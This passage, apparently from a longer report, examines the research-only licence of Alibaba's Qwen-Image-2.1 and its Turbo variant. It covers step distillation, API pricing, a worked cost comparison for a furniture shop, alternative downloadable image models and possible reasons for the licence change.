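Diffusers has a component written for the model, `QwenImage21Pipeline`, which appears on Qwen's page for the Turbo version. The page shows that this support existed by October, but not whether it was ready on 20 September. It is also unclear how soon ComfyUI could run the new model. The ComfyUI team took one day to support the first Qwen-Image and thanked users for their patience, so a delay of a week or more would have been a noticeable change, though the model's new design might have caused it.

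Unsloth's compressed version shows that an established company thought the model was worth compressing under a research licence. It is weak evidence of demand from businesses, because Unsloth would have had reason to serve hobbyists and researchers anyway.

No download figures are available to compare Qwen-Image-2.1 with the first Qwen-Image at the same age. The counter on a Hugging Face model page covers only the past month, so the older model's page no longer shows its downloads for August 2025. Likes give a rough idea of interest in the Turbo version, whose page had 496 likes and five discussions by 11 October, two days after release. People were clearly still paying attention to the series, though users can like a model without running it.

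Even a good pair of download figures wouldn't answer the main question. A server that fetches the files every night is counted each time, so it adds far more to the total than a studio that downloads them once and uses them for a year. The count for the original page also leaves out people who get the model from ModelScope or use Unsloth's version. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether someone downloaded the model to write a thesis or to make advertisements.

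The number of LoRAs would be a better measure of whether the licence discourages add-ons, but other changes in the new model should raise that number. It is much smaller than the older models, so more people can train LoRAs for it at home. It also both generates and edits images, so add-ons once spread over several Qwen models may now appear on one page. Even if Qwen-Image-2.1 ends up with as many LoRAs as Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, the licence may still have put some people off making them.

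A more useful test would be to compare who makes the add-ons. If studios and hosting companies that published LoRAs for the Apache-licensed models stop doing so for 2.1 while hobbyists carry on, the licence is a likely cause, because the change in size should have made the work easier for both groups.

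## The Turbo release and the routes to commercial use, October to December 2026

Alibaba released a faster version of the model, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, on 9 October 2026 under the same research licence. Two days later it announced two paid APIs, Pro and Turbo. A business can use the new model through these APIs or ask Alibaba for a licence to run it on its own machines. Otherwise, it has to use a different model.

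### Eight steps instead of forty

Qwen-Image-2.1 removes noise in steps, each of which runs its whole visual component once. The original model takes 40 steps by default and Turbo takes 8, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). Turbo has as many parameters as the original, so it needs about as much memory.

The Qwen team used step distillation to reduce the number of steps to eight, training a "student" model to get about as far in one step as a slower "teacher" model gets in five. Stopping the original model after eight steps would leave a noisy picture. Making each of its steps five times larger would usually give a poor picture, because the model's estimate of what noise to remove is reliable only over a short distance.

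The total time falls by less than a factor of five, because the text encoder and the VAE take as long as before. Suppose a picture takes 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, and those two parts account for 2 of them. The other 28 seconds shrink to 5.6, so the picture takes 7.6 seconds, about a quarter of the original time.

A company that rents a graphics card by the hour could make nearly four times as many pictures with Turbo for the same money. An API customer pays by the picture, so they save only if Alibaba charges less for Turbo. gen-ai.news expected the speed to help with interactive editors and large batches of images, but did not settle how well Turbo's pictures compare with those of the 40-step model.

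### How the October reports described the licence

Qwen gave Turbo the same "qwen-research" licence tag as the original, but the October reports did not mention the licence. In September gen-ai.news had warned that the licence did not permit commercial use by default. In October, however, it told readers they could host Turbo themselves or use the API, "depending on their infrastructure needs". This is misleading for businesses, which need Alibaba's permission to host the model regardless of their infrastructure.

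The Chinese reports came from an announcement by Alibaba's Qianwen AI platform. 杨 (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*, wrote on 11 October that the Pro and Turbo APIs were available and that Alibaba was releasing the Turbo weights at the same time, though the weights had already been available for two days. 钛媒体's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* and 界面's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* (2026) were shorter reports of the same news, and none of the three mentioned the licence.

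Turbo has the same research licence that Alibaba introduced with the original Qwen-Image-2.1 release on 20 September. Alibaba owns both models, so it could have chosen different terms for Turbo.

### The Pro version

Alibaba has probably not released the Pro weights. The announcement offered both versions through the API but mentioned weights only for Turbo. The summary on 杨's page lists "Pro/Turbo API" and "open-source weights" together, which could be misread to mean that both versions' weights were released, but the article itself does not support that.

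It is also unclear what Pro is. It could be a larger model, or the September model with more training. Alibaba's prices for the previous generation suggest that Pro differs from the ordinary model. In April 2026, Qianwen AI's *Pay-as-you-go pricing for API usage* listed Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro at $0.075 per image and the ordinary Qwen-Image-2.0 at $0.035. A company that tests the downloaded weights may therefore get different pictures from the Pro API.

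### Requesting a commercial licence

A business applies for a commercial licence by emailing Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, the contact that Cornelißen reported. Alibaba does not seem to have published a price, conditions or a response time. No company appears to have announced that it has a licence, so it is unclear whether Alibaba grants them routinely or only to large customers. Black Forest Labs makes the process easier by selling commercial licences for its non-commercial models through its website.

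An applicant should name every model it wants to use, because Alibaba publishes Qwen-Image-2.1 and Turbo separately and a licence that names only one might not cover the other. The applicant should also say whether it plans to fine-tune the model and whether an outside company will run the servers. Otherwise it could pay for a licence that doesn't cover how it uses the model.

### Paying for the API

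API customers don't need a commercial licence for the weights. Alibaba clearly wants businesses to use the APIs. In its October announcement, it recommended them for design, online shops and marketing, and pointed out that developers would not have to install the model or manage the computers that run it.

The service's terms govern what a customer may do with the pictures. QwenCloud, which serves customers outside China, links to a customer agreement and terms of use, and its pages carry the copyright notice of Intelligent Cloud Computing (Singapore) Private Limited. A foreign customer may therefore have a contract with a Singapore company, while a business that licenses the weights deals with a laboratory in Hangzhou. Before uploading anything, a shop should check who owns the generated pictures, whether Alibaba may keep the photographs it receives, and who pays if a photographer sues over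 a picture.

None of the October reports gave a price for the Pro or Turbo API. The best guide to Turbo's price is Z-Image-Turbo, a similar model from another Alibaba team that also takes eight steps and has 6 billion parameters. It costs $0.015 per image, or $0.03 with an option that first improves the customer's description, according to QwenCloud's *Z-Image-Turbo*. Alibaba could charge more for the new Turbo because it edits images as well as generating them.

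Prices in China may be lower. In August, 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, reported that prices there for Qwen-Image-3.0 started at 0.18 yuan (about 2.5 US cents) per image.

### A shop that needs 50,000 images a month

Suppose an online furniture shop makes 50,000 product images a month. The table shows what it would pay for models with published prices, including prices from SiliconFlow, which hosts other developers' models. The prices are from March to August 2026 and may have changed.

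| Model | Seller | Price per image | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, 2K | QwenCloud | $0.075 | $3,750 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Qianwen AI | $0.045 | $2,250 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, 1K | QwenCloud | $0.04 | $2,000 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | SiliconFlow | $0.04 | $2,000 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qianwen AI | $0.035 | $1,750 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] | SiliconFlow | $0.03 | $1,500 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | QwenCloud | $0.015 | $750 |
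| Z-Image-Turbo | SiliconFlow | $0.005 | $250 |

Z-Image-Turbo, the cheapest model, accepts only text on Alibaba's service, so it can't work from a photograph of the shop's own chair and would generate a similar one instead. The shop could use it for backgrounds, but for pictures of the actual chair it needs a model that can edit images, such as Qwen-Image-2.0 at $1,750 a month.

With Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, the shop would also pay $0.003 for each photograph it supplies, which adds $150 if it sends one per picture. QwenCloud's limit of one request a minute is a bigger problem. At one picture per request, the shop could make only 43,200 pictures in a 30-day month, 6,800 too few, so it would have to negotiate a higher limit. Z-Image-Turbo allows 120 requests a minute, enough to finish the order in about seven hours.

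These figures apply only if every picture is usable. If the shop keeps only one picture in three, it has to generate 150,000 to get 50,000 finished images, and the bill for Qwen-Image-2.0 rises to $5,250.

Leaving the licence aside, the shop would spend much less by running Qwen-Image-2.1 on its own machine. At 30 seconds a picture, one RTX 3090 would take 417 hours, or just over 17 days. The card draws about 350 watts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost about $29. At 7.6 seconds a picture, Turbo would finish in about 106 hours and use about $7 of electricity. Turbo could also make all 150,000 attempts within the month, which the standard model could not do on one card.

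Which route is cheaper therefore depends largely on the price of the licence. If Alibaba asked $500 a month, the shop would save well over $1,000 compared with Qwen-Image-2.0, before paying for the card and someone to look after it. At $2,000 a month, the API would be the better choice. A freelancer who makes 200 pictures a month would pay only $7 through the API, so applying for a licence would probably not be worth the trouble.

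### Staying with the older Qwen models

The shop could avoid the fee and the application by using the older Qwen models, which are still licensed under Apache 2.0. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, Qwen-Image-2512 and Qwen-Image-Layered cover much of what Qwen-Image-2.1 does, but the shop would have to install and switch between three models. Fitting them on an RTX 3090 can also reduce quality or speed.

A shop without a suitable computer can pay an outside host such as SiliconFlow to run an older Qwen model.

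### Other downloadable models

Several other developers have released image models that a business can run itself. Some apply different licences to different sizes of the same model, so a business can't tell which licence applies from the series name alone.

| Model | Licence on the weights | Commercial use on a company's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
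| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs) | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 9 billion parameters | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Needs a paid licence |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 32 billion parameters | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Needs a paid licence |
| FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] | No weights released | Not possible, API only |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu AI) | MIT | Allowed |

The smaller FLUX.2 [klein] is probably the closest free substitute for Qwen-Image-2.1. It generates and edits pictures, and it is small enough to run on an RTX 3090. The furniture shop would have to test whether it keeps fabrics and lettering accurate enough, since a model of that size may lose more detail than a larger one.

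Alibaba released Z-Image-Turbo under Apache 2.0 in late 2025, which makes the restriction on Qwen-Image-2.1 look stranger, since both are small models that run on ordinary graphics cards and Alibaba sells API access to both series. However, the Qwen team was also using Apache 2.0 at the time, so the Z-Image-Turbo release doesn't show that Alibaba would choose the same licence for a new model today.

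The personal site dsebastien.net reported that people discussing Qwen-Image-3.0, which they could not download, recommended Z-Image-Turbo and Krea-2-Turbo for graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. Hobbyists' recommendations are useful for finding models, but a business would need to read the licence on Krea's model before using it, because a hobbyist may have had no reason to check it.

### Why Alibaba may have changed the licence

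Alibaba does not appear to have explained the change publicly, so any account of its reasons is inferred from what it sells and what its competitors charge.

The simplest explanation is that Alibaba wants income from businesses. If the furniture shop could run Qwen-Image-2.1 freely, it would pay about $29 for electricity and nothing to Alibaba. Under the research licence, it may become an API customer paying more than $1,000 a month. Alibaba announced the paid APIs three weeks after it released the weights, which fits this explanation. Licence fees seem less important, since a company that expected to earn much from them would probably advertise a price.

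A commenter on Hacker News had already suggested this arrangement in June 2025, regretting that a new Qwen image generator had no downloadable weights. If Alibaba was worried about recovering its development costs, the commenter wrote, it could copy Black Forest Labs by giving weights to researchers and individuals and charging start-ups a reasonable fee. Alibaba's current licence works much like that, but the fee isn't known outside the company.

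Alibaba may also want to stop other hosts from undercutting it. In March 2026, SiliconFlow charged $0.005 per Z-Image-Turbo image, a third of what Alibaba charged a month later. It also sold Qwen-Image-Edit for slightly less than Alibaba did. A host that gets a model for free has no development costs to recover, so it can often charge less.

But this explanation doesn't fully account for a ban on all commercial use. Alibaba had written a narrower rule in August, when it required only large sellers of model access and work assistants to get a licence for Qwen3.8-Max. A similar rule for Qwen-Image-2.1 would have covered the big hosts without restricting freelancers.

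The size of the two models may explain the difference. Small businesses would struggle to run Qwen3.8-Max themselves, so Alibaba can earn money by charging the companies that host it. But small businesses can run Qwen-Image-2.1 without a host. If Alibaba had restricted only large hosts, its customers could have stopped paying for the API and run the model themselves.

A general move towards charging for models explains the licence change less well. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0, and its terms for Qwen3.8-Max fit the same pattern. But the Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 in August, as eWeek reported, five weeks before Qwen-Image-2.1, so Alibaba was still willing to give small businesses a capable model they could run themselves.

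One possible reason is that image models face less competition. A developer who dislikes the terms of one small language model can easily find another, but fewer free models can both generate and edit pictures well, so Alibaba might lose fewer users by restricting an image model. This is speculation, and FLUX.2 [klein], which also generates and edits pictures, weakens the argument.

The motive that best fits the available evidence is protecting API sales from other hosts and from customers running the model on their own computers. Alibaba may lose some goodwill as a result. dsebastien.net argued that without downloadable weights Qwen-Image-3.0 was just another API and had to compete on quality alone. Researchers can still download Qwen-Image-2.1's weights, which gives them a reason to choose it over a closed model, but a business that can only use the API has lost most of that advantage.

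### Whether the terms had changed by December

There is no clear sign that Alibaba relaxed the licence in the autumn. In early November, abenzerps's compressed copies of Turbo, which had about 5,660 likes by then, still carried the "qwen-research" tag. The tag is only indirect evidence about Alibaba's own licence, because abenzerps would have to update it by hand after any change.

Between then and early December, Alibaba does not seem to have announced an amendment to the licence, or a newer Qwen image model with downloadable weights under different terms, but it could have replaced the licence file without announcing it. A business about to pay for a licence should first check the file on Qwen's own page, because it would no longer need to pay if Alibaba had moved the model to Apache 2.0.
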